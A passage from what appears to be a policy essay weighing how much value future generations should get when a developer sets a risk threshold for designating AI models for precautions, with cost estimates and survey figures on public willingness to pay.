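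A second reply is that a policy can give future people some weight without letting them decide everything. Shulman and Thornley's objection is to overwhelming losses. An M of 3.5 gives a threshold of 0.7%, and the developer with 20 models would then designate all 20 instead of 18. This would cost an extra $40 billion a year, less than 0.05% of world output. Even with an infinite M, that developer would spend at most $400 billion, because it has only 20 models. The democratic objection is strong against underground colonies and permanent bans but much weaker against a moderately lower threshold.

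It is unclear how much the public would actually pay. The United States spends less than $1 per person a year on asteroid defence, by Chevalier's figures. The median American in the survey by Coleman and colleagues chose 11% of world income, which is well over $1,000 for every person on Earth, though part of that would be for people's own safety.

A better survey would describe one precaution, state its cost to each household and the risk it removes, and ask about present and future people separately. Respondents could then say how much extra they would pay for humanity to continue. Until someone runs such a survey, a developer that claims to apply the public's value of M is guessing at that value.
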